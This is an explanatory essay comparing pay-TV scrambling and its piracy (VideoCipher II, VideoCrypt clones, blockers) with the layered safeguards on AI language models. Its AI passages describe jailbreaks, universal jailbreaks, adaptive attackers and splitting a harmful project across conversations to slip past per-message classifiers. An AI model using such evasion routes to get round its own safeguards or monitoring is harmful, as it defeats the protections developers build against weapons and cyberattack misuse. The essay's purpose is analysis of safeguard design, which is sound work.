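# Pay-TV Scrambling and AI Safeguards: Does a Public Design Lead to Defeat?

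## How pay-TV access control and AI safeguards work

Satellite and cable signals also reach homes that haven't paid for them, so pay-TV operators scramble their channels and supply subscribers with equipment that restores the picture. The industry calls the system that controls which receivers can unscramble a channel "conditional access". Pirates, who watched without paying or sold others the means to do so, broke many of these systems, and operators replaced them, often several times.

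Companies that offer AI language models have a similar problem. A capable model can explain things that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, so its developer adds safeguards, which are layers meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. Users find ways around some of them, and the developer patches the gaps.

Pay-TV access control and AI safeguards both protect products that customers already hold or use, and a few of those customers will study the protection to find ways to defeat it. The pay-TV record is mixed on whether such protection fails once outsiders know its design. Some schemes were broken within months, while others held for years even after their design leaked. The outcome depends a good deal on what leaked and who could use it.

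### From broadcast to picture

*Functional model of a conditional access system*, by a working group of European broadcasters (EBU Project Group B/CA, 1995), distinguishes scrambling from encryption, which people often confuse. Scrambling makes the picture and sound unintelligible. Encryption protects the secret keys that are sent with the scrambled signal so that the receiver can unscramble it. According to the ITU (1992), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the purpose of scrambling is to leave a programme with no value to unauthorised users.

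In a typical system of the 1990s the chain had five steps.

1. At the station, a scrambler alters the picture under the direction of a control word, a short-lived key. The EBU group gave 60 bits as the typical length and 2 to 10 seconds as the typical lifetime.
2. The station cannot broadcast the control word openly. It sends a control message with the programme instead: data from which a genuine card can compute the control word.
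3. The decoder, the box between the aerial and the television, picks the control message out of the signal and passes it to the smartcard, a plastic card with a chip in it that the subscriber has slotted into the box.
4. The card checks whether the subscriber may watch this channel. If so, it combines the control message with a secret stored in the chip and returns the control word.
5. The decoder unscrambles the picture with that control word until the next one takes over.

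The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Copyright and DRM* (2020), writes the card's calculation for one family of systems as

CW = MAC(K; M₁, M₂, M₃, M₄)

Here CW is the control word, M₁ to M₄ are successive control messages, and K is a master key inside the card. MAC stands for message authentication code, a calculation that mixes a message with a key so that nobody without the key can produce the result. Anyone with a dish can receive the messages. If the calculation is sound, outsiders can know how it works too and still be unable to unscramble the channel, as long as K stays in the card.

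Guessing the control word is impractical. A 60-bit word has about 1.15 billion billion possible values, and a pirate would have to try half of them on average before the word expired. Even with a full ten seconds, that would take about 58 million billion guesses a second. In 1985 Anderson found a mathematical shortcut for attacking the kind of generator that the EuroCrypt system used to turn control words into scrambling instructions. He regards it as a matter for hobbyists, and commercial pirates attacked the card instead.

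Two features of the chain made the card worth attacking. Every decoder tuned to a channel needs the same control word at the same moment, so all the cards must produce the same output. Markus Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* lists this among the weaknesses of VideoCrypt, the system the British satellite broadcaster Sky used in the 1990s. Where every card also holds the same master secret, a pirate who extracts it from one card can supply everybody.

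The other feature is the signal's limited capacity. Anderson estimates that an operator could send about ten messages a second. At that rate, sending a separate permission to each of five million subscribers would take nearly six days, so operators mostly sent refusals, messages telling particular cards to stop working because their owners had not paid. A pirate's copy can be made to ignore the message that shuts off a genuine card.

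Pay-TV operators put the crucial secret in millions of living rooms, despite the apparent risk, because they could replace the card that held it. The circuitry that scrambles and unscrambles video was expensive in 1990, and operators wanted it in a mass-produced chip with a long life. But they may have to change the keys after any break in security. They therefore put the circuitry in the decoder and the keys in a card they could send by post. The EBU group listed card replacement among the ways to recover from piracy, and warned that systems with the same functions built into the decoder usually cannot change in response to pirates.

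A new card still cost several dollars per subscriber when a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month, and Anderson reports that operators did not want to issue one more than once a year. (Decoders have since become so cheap that operators often solder the card in and replace the whole box.) The broadcasters did not expect the card to be unbreakable. The EBU group wrote that "no CA [conditional access] technology can deliver perfect security", and wanted technology, law and deterrence together to make piracy difficult or unprofitable enough to keep it rare.

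Pay-TV equipment went through three generations. Analogue systems, available since the 1970s, distorted the picture, for example by inverting it or removing its timing pulses. Hybrid systems, from the late 1980s, still broadcast an analogue picture but scrambled it using a cryptographic control word from a smartcard. VideoCrypt, for example, cut each line of the picture and swapped the two parts. Digital systems, which took over in richer countries in the early 2000s, encrypt the whole digital stream and use the smartcard much as before.

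Knowledge of the design did more damage to analogue systems than to hybrid or digital ones. Cryptography was not essential to decoding an analogue channel, as Kuhn notes, so a person who understood the scrambling method could build a box to reverse it. In a hybrid or digital system, that person still lacked the control words needed to descramble the channel.

### The layers on a deployed AI model

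A language model is a program that produces text by calculating with a vast set of learned numbers, called weights. Developers build some safeguards into the weights and place others around them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its safeguards in *Path to Astra* (2026), shortly before it released GPT-6 Astra. That model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The three safeguards OpenAI described are refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection and disruption of threats after the event. Developers usually also add a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions.

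Refusal training comes first, before the model reaches any customer. The developer trains the model on dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them or for answering only the harmless part. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's training included jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to answer what it should refuse. The model's learned refusals are stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so the developer has no separate component to replace, as a pay-TV operator does with a card.

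The system prompt is text that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's message. It might limit the model to questions about a shop's products, or forbid certain subjects. Because it is text, it is easy to rewrite, but it is only as reliable as the training that makes the model follow it. OpenAI trains its models to rank system and developer instructions above the user's, and tests whether a user can overturn that ranking.

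Classifiers are separate models that read requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Astra has two tiers. A fast classifier scans messages in every conversation and checks only whether they relate to biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. If they do, a slower model trained to reason about safety compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. For some uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the main model's internal activity while it is still writing. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while another check determines whether it can continue. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

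Account monitoring works over days or months. No check on a single message will catch a user who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over many conversations. OpenAI sends accounts that exceed a risk threshold to closer automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then suspend or ban the user, or switch the account to a stricter setting in which the model itself refuses a wider range of requests. OpenAI also gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations help that it withholds from everyone else.

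A developer can change many of these safeguards without building a new model. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A month earlier it had changed the biology safeguards on a predecessor, Fable 5. Those safeguards respond to some biology questions by switching the user to a less capable model, and they had been doing this to people who asked about their own lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut such switches by about 85% in the company's testing. By contrast, a pay-TV operator whose cards wrongly blocked paying viewers might have had to post millions of new ones.

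All of that assumes a hosted model, one that runs only on the developer's servers. The user sends text and receives text back, while the weights stay behind the developer's security controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machine and alter them. The developer cannot enforce its classifiers or account monitoring there, because whoever runs the model decides which safeguards to use and writes the system prompt. Refusal training comes with the download because its effects are stored in the weights, but the user can change those weights.

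### Kerckhoffs's principle and the meanings of "public"

The classic rule about public designs comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second, which has lasted longest, is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and usually state it as a requirement that a system stay secure even when everything except the key is known.

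He used "secrecy" to refer to the tables, code books and machines that a cipher requires, and he expressly excluded the key. An army has to issue this equipment to many officers, and the enemy may capture it whenever one of them takes part in an engagement. He therefore wanted the ministry of war to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries were free to copy.

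A key is small, and the correspondents can change it. Kerckhoffs required keys to be changeable, but he called this a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through the many mishaps of a long campaign. He also rejected the view that a cipher need only hold for the three or four hours in which an order matters, because an enemy who works out a key can immediately read every later message that uses it. Pay-TV has both short-lived and long-lived secrets. A stolen control word unlocks a few seconds of a film, whereas a stolen master key unlocks the channel until the operator manages to change it.

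Kerckhoffs's principle allows an operator to keep a design secret but not to rely on that secrecy. Even people who studied the same cards disagree about how much secrecy adds. Kuhn concluded that obscure programming and customised processors protect a card for only a few days, and he cited Kerckhoffs in recommending flexible key management instead. Anderson, who also considered later cards, reports that manufacturers eventually made forgery much harder by building secret algorithms into the chip's hardware. An attacker then had to trace thousands of logic gates, which only a handful of laboratories could do. Vigorous prosecutions also helped protect those cards, and the industry won over many of the capable laboratories with consultancy deals. The secret hardware was therefore not the only reason forgery became harder, though it seems to have helped.

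"The design is public" can describe three different situations. In the mildest, outsiders know the algorithm, the method the system uses. Kuhn's description of VideoCrypt cites a European patent application, which anyone can read, and the EBU group published its model of the whole chain in a technical journal. Neither document contains a working key. OpenAI's description of its two tiers of classifiers is also public in this sense, although the company withholds details it thinks would help attackers.

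The problem is worse when outsiders have the secret key or the code that contains it. Anderson describes someone who bought a second-hand PC, looked at the disk out of curiosity and recovered a pay-TV operator's entire subscriber management system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts could then write software that behaved exactly like a subscriber's card, except that it would ignore an order to switch itself off.

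AI safeguards have no close equivalent of that key. A control word depends on a number the pirate does not have, whereas a refusal depends on the content of a request, which the attacker writes. The closest things to a stolen key are the developer's internal policies or a copy of the classifier, which an attacker could use to practice in private. OpenAI gave its own testers this kind of advantage, because much of its internal testing used the safeguard policies and the model's private reasoning, which customers cannot see.

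Finally, the attacker may have the device itself. A pay-TV pirate could subscribe, take the card to a laboratory and open it at leisure. Kuhn judged that pirates will reverse engineer any security chip within weeks if they see a chance of making a million dollars from it, so a pirate who had the card tended to get the key as well. An attacker can likewise have a copy of an open-weight model, which has no tamper-resistant casing. A hosted model stays with its provider, but an attacker can send it repeated requests and learn from the replies. An adaptive attacker is one who knows how a defence works, or finds out from its responses, and adjusts to it.

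### Three meanings of "defeated"

Reports of a broken system group together events that differ in how much they matter to its operator. For example, an expert may break the system once. In 1995 Kuhn recovered VideoCrypt pictures by image processing alone, without any secret from a card, but he needed a university supercomputer to keep pace with the broadcast. By 2000 a PC was enough, but by then the hybrid systems were nearing the end of their use in richer countries.

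A break becomes a business when someone packages it for people with no technical skill. Some card owners recorded the stream of control words for a programme and posted it online. Anderson calls this a minor nuisance, because few viewers would buy or build the adapter that connected a PC to their decoder. Anyone who bought a cloned card could use it without an adapter or technical skill, and in the mid-1990s pirates were selling clones within months of each new official card.

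The most serious defeat is piracy so widespread that the operator has to replace the system. By mid-1995 Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards, most of them sold by mail order from Dublin. Anderson's general figures allow a rough estimate of when replacement is worthwhile. Losing 5% of a $20 monthly subscription costs the operator $12 a year per subscriber, while a new card costs several dollars. Replacing the cards would save money if it ended piracy for a year, but might not if pirates cloned the new ones after three months.

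These events have counterparts in AI. A specialist may find a jailbreak that works on one request. A universal jailbreak, which works on most forbidden requests, is closer to the cloned card, since others can reuse it without understanding it. If enough people did so, the developer would have to retrain the model, rebuild the safeguards or withdraw the product. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this kind. It aims to ensure that finding them takes considerable time and effort, a goal much like the one European broadcasters settled for in 1995.

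A single break can do more harm in AI than in pay-TV. A broadcaster can ignore one engineer who watches films for free, but a developer guarding against biological weapons has to consider one determined user. OpenAI works on the assumption that such a person would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one answer getting past one layer. In cybersecurity, it prioritizes jailbreaks that others could reuse, but it still considers narrow failures that would supply an important step in a severe attack.

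## VideoCipher II in the United States, 1986 to the early 1990s

### Scrambling without a key

Early American pay channels scrambled their pictures by weakening or removing the synchronisation pulses, which mark the start of each line an analogue television set draws. The set then couldn't align the lines and showed a jumble. Some channels also inverted the picture, so that white became black. The subscriber's decoder restored the pulses and reversed any inversion.

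Neither method used a secret key, and an oscilloscope, which plots a signal's voltage on a screen, showed much of what the broadcaster had done to the signal. A patient technician could compare the scrambled signal with an ordinary one, see what was missing and build a circuit to replace it. Paleotronic's *The Adventures of Captain Midnight* calls such scrambling "security by obscurity", and it lasted until hobbyists worked out how the boxes functioned. Pirate decoders then went on sale by mail order, and some hobbyists sent plans for them to electronics magazines.

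Operators tried varying the scrambling over time, or adding a control channel that told each decoder whether it was allowed to work. Wechselberger (1987), in *Encryption-Based Security Systems*, explained that neither change helped much. A pirate's box could ignore the control channel because decoding the picture required no information from it. Switching the inversion on and off at random added little if the signal also carried a marker showing whether it was on. Wechselberger was an engineer at Oak, which ran a scrambled over-the-air channel in Los Angeles in the early 1980s. Oak had about 380,000 subscribers there and estimated that at least 50,000 pirate boxes were in use. The boxes sold for $200 to $400 each and unlocked a single channel.

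Guillou and Giachetti (1994) pointed out in *Encipherment and Conditional Access* that elaborate scrambling of analogue television spoiled the picture unless the decoder was expensive. Their example is Discret 1, the first system of the French channel Canal-Plus, which shifted each line of the picture by one of three amounts. Its control word stayed the same for a month and had only 16 bits, so a pirate could try all 65,536 values. The channel still made a lot of money, and by 1994 about 3.5 million subscribers used the system.

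### Why HBO scrambled its satellite signal

The American film channel HBO began sending its programmes to cable companies by satellite in 1975, and a year later people began picking up satellite television with backyard dishes. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Satellite Home Viewers Act of 1988* (1988), courts and the federal regulator treated this as illegal until Congress passed the Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984. The 1984 Act legalised the dishes and let their owners watch unscrambled channels free, but it raised the penalties for receiving scrambled channels without permission. Channels that wanted dish owners to pay now had a strong reason to scramble. The committee also reports that the number of dishes grew from about 5,000 in 1980 to more than 2 million by 1988, while the price of a complete system fell from as much as $36,000 to $1,000 or less.

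HBO had decided to adopt VideoCipher, a system made by M/A-COM Linkabit, before the Act. Heimbach (1983) set out the plan in *Securing a Satellite Distributed Television Signal*. This first version rearranged parts of each frame in any of 50 million ways. HBO intended it for cable companies, which would unscramble the signal and pass it on to their customers. By March 1985 the plan had become a $10 million project. The Los Angeles Times' *Pay-TV Networks to Scramble Signals* reported that M/A-COM and HBO expected home dish owners to be a more lucrative market than HBO's 5,500 cable affiliates.

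HBO began scrambling full time on 15 January 1986 with a cheaper version, VideoCipher II. It told dish owners to buy a decoder for $395 and pay $12.95 a month. Many of them had already spent thousands of dollars on a dish, and sales of new dishes collapsed. John MacDougall, a dish dealer in Florida, took a part-time job at a station that transmitted programmes to satellites. Shortly after midnight on 27 April, he used its transmitter to send the satellite a stronger signal than HBO's, replacing a film for four and a half minutes with a complaint about the channel's prices. He did not need to break the scrambling to do this. He became known as "Captain Midnight", pleaded guilty to operating a satellite transmitter illegally, and received a $5,000 fine and a year's probation.

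### A weak picture and a strong soundtrack

VideoCipher II protected the picture and the sound in very different ways. Emery (1986) described the difference in *Satellite Scrambling Rumor*, posted to Usenet, an early online discussion network, six days after full-time scrambling began. The system inverted the picture and removed its synchronisation pulses, both familiar methods. It digitised the sound and encrypted it with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government had published for general use.

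Three years earlier, Heimbach had called constant inversion "totally unacceptable" for HBO's signal and had argued for scrambling picture and sound equally well. According to Emery, the design changed because the original VideoCipher was too complex and expensive for home viewers. He thought a competent hobbyist could restore the picture with a few dollars' worth of parts, but not the sound.

The DES algorithm was public, and Heimbach gave this as a reason to trust it, since Americans had had access to it for years and repeated attacks had not compromised it. Its security depended on a 56-bit key. VideoCipher II changed the key for the sound tens of times a second and broadcast the new keys in encrypted form, using a chain of longer-lived keys. One key covered the programme and another covered the service (the channel or package). The service key changed about once a month, and the system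 sent it to each customer encrypted with a key belonging to that customer's decoder. The general scheme was also public. *Key signal encryption and distribution system for controlling scrambling*, a European patent application by Newby, described a DES-based way of sending keys to subscribers.

A pirate trying to break DES by guessing keys would have done better to target the monthly key than the short-lived ones. A 56-bit key has about 72 million billion possible values, so to have an even chance of finding it within 30 days, the pirate would need to try about 14 billion keys a second, far more than a small workshop could manage in 1986.

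Viewers could also avoid the scrambling entirely, because HBO was still sending its programmes unscrambled by microwave in more than 300 metropolitan areas. Equipment to receive them had sold for as little as $59. Emery thought roughly as many people stole HBO this way as with satellite dishes.

### Pirates copied the decoder

The first reports of a break came a year after the launch. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) quoted MacDougall saying that hackers could defeat HBO's supposedly unbreakable scrambler, while most of the companies using it insisted that nobody had. They may have meant different things by "defeat". Wechselberger, writing the same year, called a system "compromised" if pirates could get in but the operator could still shut them out, and "broken" only if the operator no longer could. By his definition, VideoCipher II was compromised, partly by cloned decoders, but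 not broken. He worked for a competitor, Oak, and had no reason to flatter VideoCipher II, although pirates had also compromised one of Oak's systems.

Court records from the following years show how the piracy worked. HBO switched on a subscriber's decoder by broadcasting a permission addressed to its unique number. In *United States of America versus Charles Leslie Harrell* (1993), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit described decoder modules fitted with a chip that carried the number of a paying customer's decoder. When HBO authorised that customer, every copy with the same number started working too. The court also quoted another appeals court's account of a pirate who had opened the sealed module and replaced its microprocessor with one running modified software. Both kinds of pirate decoder still used DES as its designers intended, with keys that the system supplied.

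A copyright case provides further evidence that pirates took the system's own software. The film channels HBO and Showtime sued a company that had paid for the production and distribution of descrambling software. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the 1990 appeal, *Cable/Home Commc’n Corp. v. Network Prods., Inc*, that software included 86% of the channels' copyrighted computer program. A pirate who had found a mathematical weakness in DES would have had little use for most of that code.

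Heimbach had wanted pirate descramblers to be prohibitively expensive to make in small numbers, even if someone broke the cipher. Pirates instead bought genuine descramblers and changed a chip, which according to the Fifth Circuit cost the user about $300. One dish dealer told Congress that competitors who sold altered decoders made an average profit of $1,000 or more on each, and could then sell the dish at cost, a price honest dealers couldn't match. VideoCipher II's success also made each altered decoder more valuable. *The VideoCipher II Satellite Television Scrambling System* (Medress, 1987) reported that more than 50 programming services had adopted it, so a single modified box could unlock most of the programming worth watching.

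By September 1988 the satellite industry's trade association estimated that 350,000 to 400,000 decoders were pirated and about 400,000 were untampered, which would mean pirates had altered nearly half of the decoders in use. Counts from this period don't agree well. In June 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Scrambling Over Satellite Dishes Renewed* reported that only about 500,000 of the 2.3 million homes with dishes had descramblers, a count that probably left out most of the pirates.

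### Countermeasures and replacement

General Instrument, which now owned M/A-COM's VideoCipher business, first tried to control the damage without replacing the decoders. It planned to monitor decoder distribution more closely. When broadcasters found a customer's address in a clone, they could switch it off, which would also shut down every other copy using that address. They sent frequent countermeasures, and in the early 1990s they began changing the most important keys almost daily instead of monthly. Pirates responded with add-on modems that fetched the new keys by telephone.

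Congress raised the maximum penalty for making or selling a pirate decoder to a $500,000 fine and five years in prison for each device. Actual sentences could be much lighter. Charles Harrell, whom an undercover agent caught altering modules in 1990, got three years' probation, four months in a halfway house and a $3,000 fine.

None of this stopped the growth of piracy. In January 1992, General Instrument estimated that more than 600,000 Americans were using illegally altered descramblers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Signal Descrambler Aims to Foil Satellite-Dish ‘Pirates’*. The company planned to give new descramblers to about 250,000 legitimate users of VideoCipher II. If both numbers are right, about 70% of the old decoders still in use were pirated. General Instrument had a reason to estimate high, because it had a new product to sell to those pirates. But the Museum of Broadcast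 Communications' *Scrambled Signals* also suggests that few dish owners paid. It gives an estimate that only 10% of the country's three million dish owners were subscribers after six years of scrambling.

The replacement came in two forms, VideoCipher II Plus and VideoCipher RS. General Instrument had announced VideoCipher II Plus for June 1989, but the Museum dates its release to late 1991. It combined the work of several chips in one, and the unit stopped working if anyone tried to copy or replace that chip. VideoCipher RS, for "renewable security", added a card slot. If pirates broke the system again, the company could send subscribers a new card instead of a new decoder.

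The free upgrades cost General Instrument more than $50 million, or about $200 for each legitimate user, whereas a pay-TV smartcard cost several dollars to replace. This high cost helps explain why the company put up with heavy piracy for years before it acted. It hoped to recover the money by selling new decoders at $399 to $500 to pirates whose screens had gone dark. At the lower price, sales to a fifth of them would have brought in about $50 million, before subtracting manufacturing costs and the dealers' share.

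The old data stream carried the permissions and keys for VideoCipher II. Channels couldn't turn it off until their paying customers had new equipment, so they sent the old and new streams side by side for a time. General Instrument expected to cut off the old decoders in the autumn of 1992. HBO dropped the old stream at about that time, and other film and pay-per-view channels did so in 1993, but some networks kept it longer. By April 1994, Robichaux (1994), in *Re*, was warning that VideoCipher II Plus decoders would also stop working when channels dropped the II Plus stream. General Instrument later moved its customers to a digital system, DigiCipher 2.

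### The public cipher and the hidden chip

Pirates got into VideoCipher II through the software, addresses and keys that the manufacturer had hidden inside the customer's box, not through DES, the part anyone could study. That fits Kerckhoffs's principle. Wechselberger had made the same argument in 1987, writing that in a well-designed system the operator could let pirates have the hardware, the circuit diagrams and even the algorithm, as long as it controlled the keys.

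The picture scrambling was also public knowledge, and hobbyists could undo it almost immediately. But like the older analogue systems, it had no key to keep secret, so it is a weaker counterexample than it seems.

The weak picture scrambling probably contributed little to the mass piracy. Viewers who paid $300 for a chip were paying for the sound, since they could have had the picture for much less. If M/A-COM had also encrypted the picture with DES, an altered decoder would have unscrambled it too, because it received the same permissions as a genuine one. General Instrument seems to have agreed, since VideoCipher II Plus left the picture scrambling unchanged and an old decoder could still display its pictures.

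For some programmes a silent picture was good enough. In November 1991 HBO sent an investigator to a St. Louis bar that was showing one of its boxing matches. In *Home Box Office v. Carlim, Inc* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that the investigator never heard the sound, yet could report a boxer's injured eye and the moment when the fight ended. (The bar had a pirate chip anyway.) HBO had accepted weaker protection for the picture to make the decoder affordable, and this mattered more for sport than for films.

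The case is limited evidence of the strength of DES. Pirates had little reason to attack the cipher while a $300 chip gave them everything it protected. Their choice shows only that DES was harder to defeat than the box around it.

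## VideoCrypt and Sky's replacement cards, 1989 to 1998

VideoCipher II was expensive to repair because its secrets were inside the decoder. The British broadcaster Sky chose a system that kept its secrets in a smartcard, which Sky could replace by post. News Datacom, an Israeli company that Rupert Murdoch had set up to scramble Sky's signal, introduced the system, VideoCrypt, in 1989. Over the next decade Sky's cards included series 07, 09, 10, 11 and 12, and somebody broke each of them. The secrets of the 07 card ended up in free software, while those of the 11 and 12 cards never became public.

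### How the card unscrambled the picture

VideoCrypt cut each line of the picture at one of 256 possible points and swapped the two pieces, so a line running ABCDEFGH might be broadcast as FGHABCDE. Unlike VideoCipher II, it left the sound unscrambled.

Kuhn (1996) explained in *Some technical details about Videocrypt* how the decoder found the cuts. The station broadcast a 32-byte control message several times a second, in lines of the signal that the screen does not show. About every 2.5 seconds, the card put one of these messages through a secret function and returned a 60-bit control word. The decoder fed the control word into a generator, which produced a cut point for each line until the next control word arrived, about 36,000 visible lines later on a British television.

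News Datacom designed the function so that collecting messages and answers would not reveal it. Each message also carried a four-byte signature, which the card checked before answering. Without that check, a pirate could have probed the function with specially chosen messages or sent the card commands to unlock more channels.

Much of the design was public. Cohen and Hashkes described it in a US patent, *System for controlling access to broadcast transmissions*, which was based on an Israeli application of November 1989 and also had a European version. They specified identical decoders with no secret keys in them, and cards that all computed the same answer. They considered it an advantage that a subscriber could take a card to another subscriber's house and watch there. The patent also refers to an annex containing a smartcard program in machine-readable form. It is unclear whether Sky's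 cards ever ran that program, and Kuhn did not suggest the patent as a source of the later leak.

### Switching cards off over the air

Control messages also carried orders to individual cards, but there was little capacity for these orders. At Anderson's rough rate of ten messages a second, authorising five million subscribers one at a time would take nearly six days. *Copyright and DRM* gives the time as "over a week", which would fit a rate closer to eight a second.

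For VideoCrypt, Kuhn's notes imply that only about two messages a second reached the card, which would lengthen the job to 29 days. But one message could address up to 16 cards if their numbers began the same way, so a station that filled every message could have finished in a little under two days. It would then have had to start again, because a card receives nothing while its decoder is switched off. This is why operators preferred refusals, or "deny" messages.

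A deny message works only if it reaches the card. In 1992 pirates began selling a modified version of the decoder chip that passed messages to the card. The modified chip checked each message against the number of the card in the slot and blocked any addressed to that card, so a customer could cancel the subscription and keep watching. The pirates did not need any of the card's secrets to do this. John McCormac, an Irish writer who followed the piracy trade in newsletters and handbooks, recorded the chip's name as the "KENtucky Fried Chip" in *Pay TV FAQ* (1995). The chip was too expensive to spread widely, but cheaper blockers followed in 1994.

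### Clones of the 07 card

In early 1993 somebody obtained the secret functions of several VideoCrypt channels, including Sky, which was then using the 07 card. Kuhn did not know how, but he thought that either an insider at News Datacom had leaked them or somebody had read the memory of the card's chip, which was very difficult but possible. The Australian Financial Review's *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers* (2002) gives another explanation. Adi Shamir, a leading cryptographer, had designed the algorithm, but a former employee told the newspaper that the early cards left out part of it to save money, and that this let the pirates in. Neither of Kuhn's explanations requires a weakness in the algorithm, but the newspaper's leaves open the possibility that the shortened version was weak.

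Most of the channels used the same function and differed only in a 32-byte table of keys, so one leak exposed nearly all of them. The Adult Channel later issued a new card, but pirates soon had the new table, according to McCormac's newsletter Syndicated Hack Watch (1994). Anyone could buy a card containing the new keys, so changing only the keys did not help for long.

The clones were small circuit boards with a cheap microcontroller. They computed the control word and exchanged data with the decoder, but left out the parts of the genuine program that handled activation, deactivation and pay-per-view. Some pirates did without a card and programmed the decoder's own chip to compute the control word, because News Datacom had not protected that chip's program from being read.

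Software followed in March 1994, when Kuhn, then at the University of Erlangen in Germany, and others released Season7, a program that let a PC stand in for the card. They wanted to watch the seventh and last season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* on Sky, which did not sell subscriptions to Germans. Kuhn is therefore both a participant in this history and its best technical source. A writer for the electronics site Hackaday who tried the program in Britain remembers it as cumbersome and unreliable, but anybody with a suitable adapter could copy it for free.

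### An identity check that the decoders did not enforce

News Datacom had expected counterfeit cards. The decoder was supposed to test each card with the Fiat-Shamir protocol, a published method for proving that you know a secret number without revealing it. A genuine card has a number V, which it announces, and a secret number S, chosen so that S² = V. The arithmetic is modulo a very large number N, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by N. The card's maker produces N by multiplying two primes, which it keeps secret. Without the primes, nobody can find S from V in a reasonable time.

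One round of the test has four steps.

1. The card picks a random number R and sends the decoder X = R².
2. The decoder passes on a random question from the broadcaster, either 0 or 1.
3. The card answers Y = R if the question was 0, and Y = R × S if it was 1.
4. The decoder checks that Y² = X in the first case, or that Y² = X × V in the second.

A genuine card always passes, because (R × S)² = R² × S² = X × V. An impostor that does not know S can prepare an X that works for one of the questions but not both, so it has an even chance of passing each round and about one chance in a million of passing twenty.

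The mathematics was sound, but the decoders did not apply it properly. Kuhn notes that first-generation decoders ran the test but did not reject cards that failed. The proof depends on a fresh R each time, but decoders kept no record of the X values they had seen, so a clone could pass by repeating answers recorded from a genuine card. Sky could not fix this by mailing out new cards, because the fault was in the decoder. A stricter decoder would not have stopped every pirate, because some were already replacing the chip that ran the test.

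### Countermeasures against the clones

Pirates rushed their clones to market because, as Anderson explains, a pirate who could sell a 99% correct copy after three weeks would wipe out a competitor who took three months to make one that was 99.9% correct. The clones therefore had bugs and missing parts of the program, which made them react differently from genuine cards to some unusual messages. Operators bought clones, looked for these differences and sent messages that only a genuine card would answer correctly. This cut off the pirates' customers without disrupting legitimate subscribers.

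The 09 card, which Sky introduced in 1994, gave News Datacom more ways to do this. A control message could now contain tiny programs for the card to run, and their results could affect the control word. Kuhn describes how these programs jumped into parts of the card's own machine code that were designed to be hard to understand and hard to move to another type of chip. A pirate who had copied everything the card normally did could still be defeated by a message that made the card do something new.

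Accounts differ on how long these countermeasures worked. In March 1994 Syndicated Hack Watch reported that hackers had solved some of them within minutes. Kuhn also found that the clones' errors were easy to find and correct each time. Yet in *Pay-TV clone decryption becomes illegal in Europe* (1998) he wrote that countermeasures had often made pirate cards useless within a few days. McCormac wrote his newsletter for hackers and probably picked out their quickest successes. Pirates also had to get each correction to their customers after finding it.

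At first, customers had to send their clones back and wait perhaps a few days. In October 1993, Syndicated Hack Watch (1993) described plans to send new codes to dealers by modem, so that they could update a customer's card in the shop within hours. By 1995, the more expensive clones had a keypad and a battery. After a countermeasure, the owner rang an answering machine, listened to a string of numbers and typed them in.

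The pirates had trouble keeping secrets too. Many of their cards used the same protected microcontroller, and in April 1995 somebody published a way to read its contents. McCormac reports that this exposed the programs in those cards to every competitor and hobbyist.

### The 09 and 10 cards

By early 1994 countermeasures were no longer enough, and Sky began sending out the 09 card. Sky never issued an 08 card. According to *Has DSS Been Hacked?*, an article about the American satellite system that used related technology, Sky had planned one but dropped it because it was almost identical to the broken 07.

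Sky switched to the 09 card's new function on 18 May 1994, and every clone stopped working. Pirates called the day "Dark Wednesday". Sky switched earlier than it had intended, but sources disagree on how much earlier. *Has DSS Been Hacked?* gives ten months. Syndicated Hack Watch reported that Sky's lawyer had told an Irish court the new card could not be introduced before November, which would make it about six months. Kuhn noticed that the month counter in Sky's messages jumped from May to August on the day of the switch, and inferred that Sky might have planned the switch for August.

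Pirates had a working copy of the 09 function by June, but it worked for only a few weeks before Sky changed the codes. Working PC programs did not return until just before Christmas, so the 09 card gave Sky about half a year without reliable clones. Sky disabled the new programs on 4 January 1995, but updated versions appeared, and Sky issued a new countermeasure every few weeks for much of that year.

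There was still some piracy during that half-year, however. The code fragment that leaked in June let hackers write messages that a genuine card would accept as coming from Sky. Some wrote a program called Phoenix to test this, and commercial pirates obtained it and used it to reactivate cards that Sky had switched off and to unlock every channel on the cheapest subscription. Sky at first took a few days to switch the cards off again, and later only a few hours. The pirates responded by selling Phoenix with a blocker, a small device between the card and the decoder that blocked commands addressed to that card.

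The blockers stopped only messages that carried the number of the card in the slot. Sky could also write to the 09 card's memory with broadcast messages that did not carry that number, and it used them to disable many of the revived cards while they were in their blockers. McCormac reports that one of these countermeasures effectively locked the card. By the time Sky used it, working clones were making blockers irrelevant.

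Sky switched to the 10 card on 31 October 1995. The card contained a second chip, custom-made for Sky, to make it harder to copy. In *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7* (2000), Kuhn wrote that the new function had never become publicly known, although two commercial pirates, one in Ireland and one in Germany, had each reconstructed it. Season7 and similar programs could no longer imitate Sky's card. Viewers who wanted to watch without subscribing now had to buy a clone, and three weeks after the switch one seller was quoting 498 German marks, about £200.

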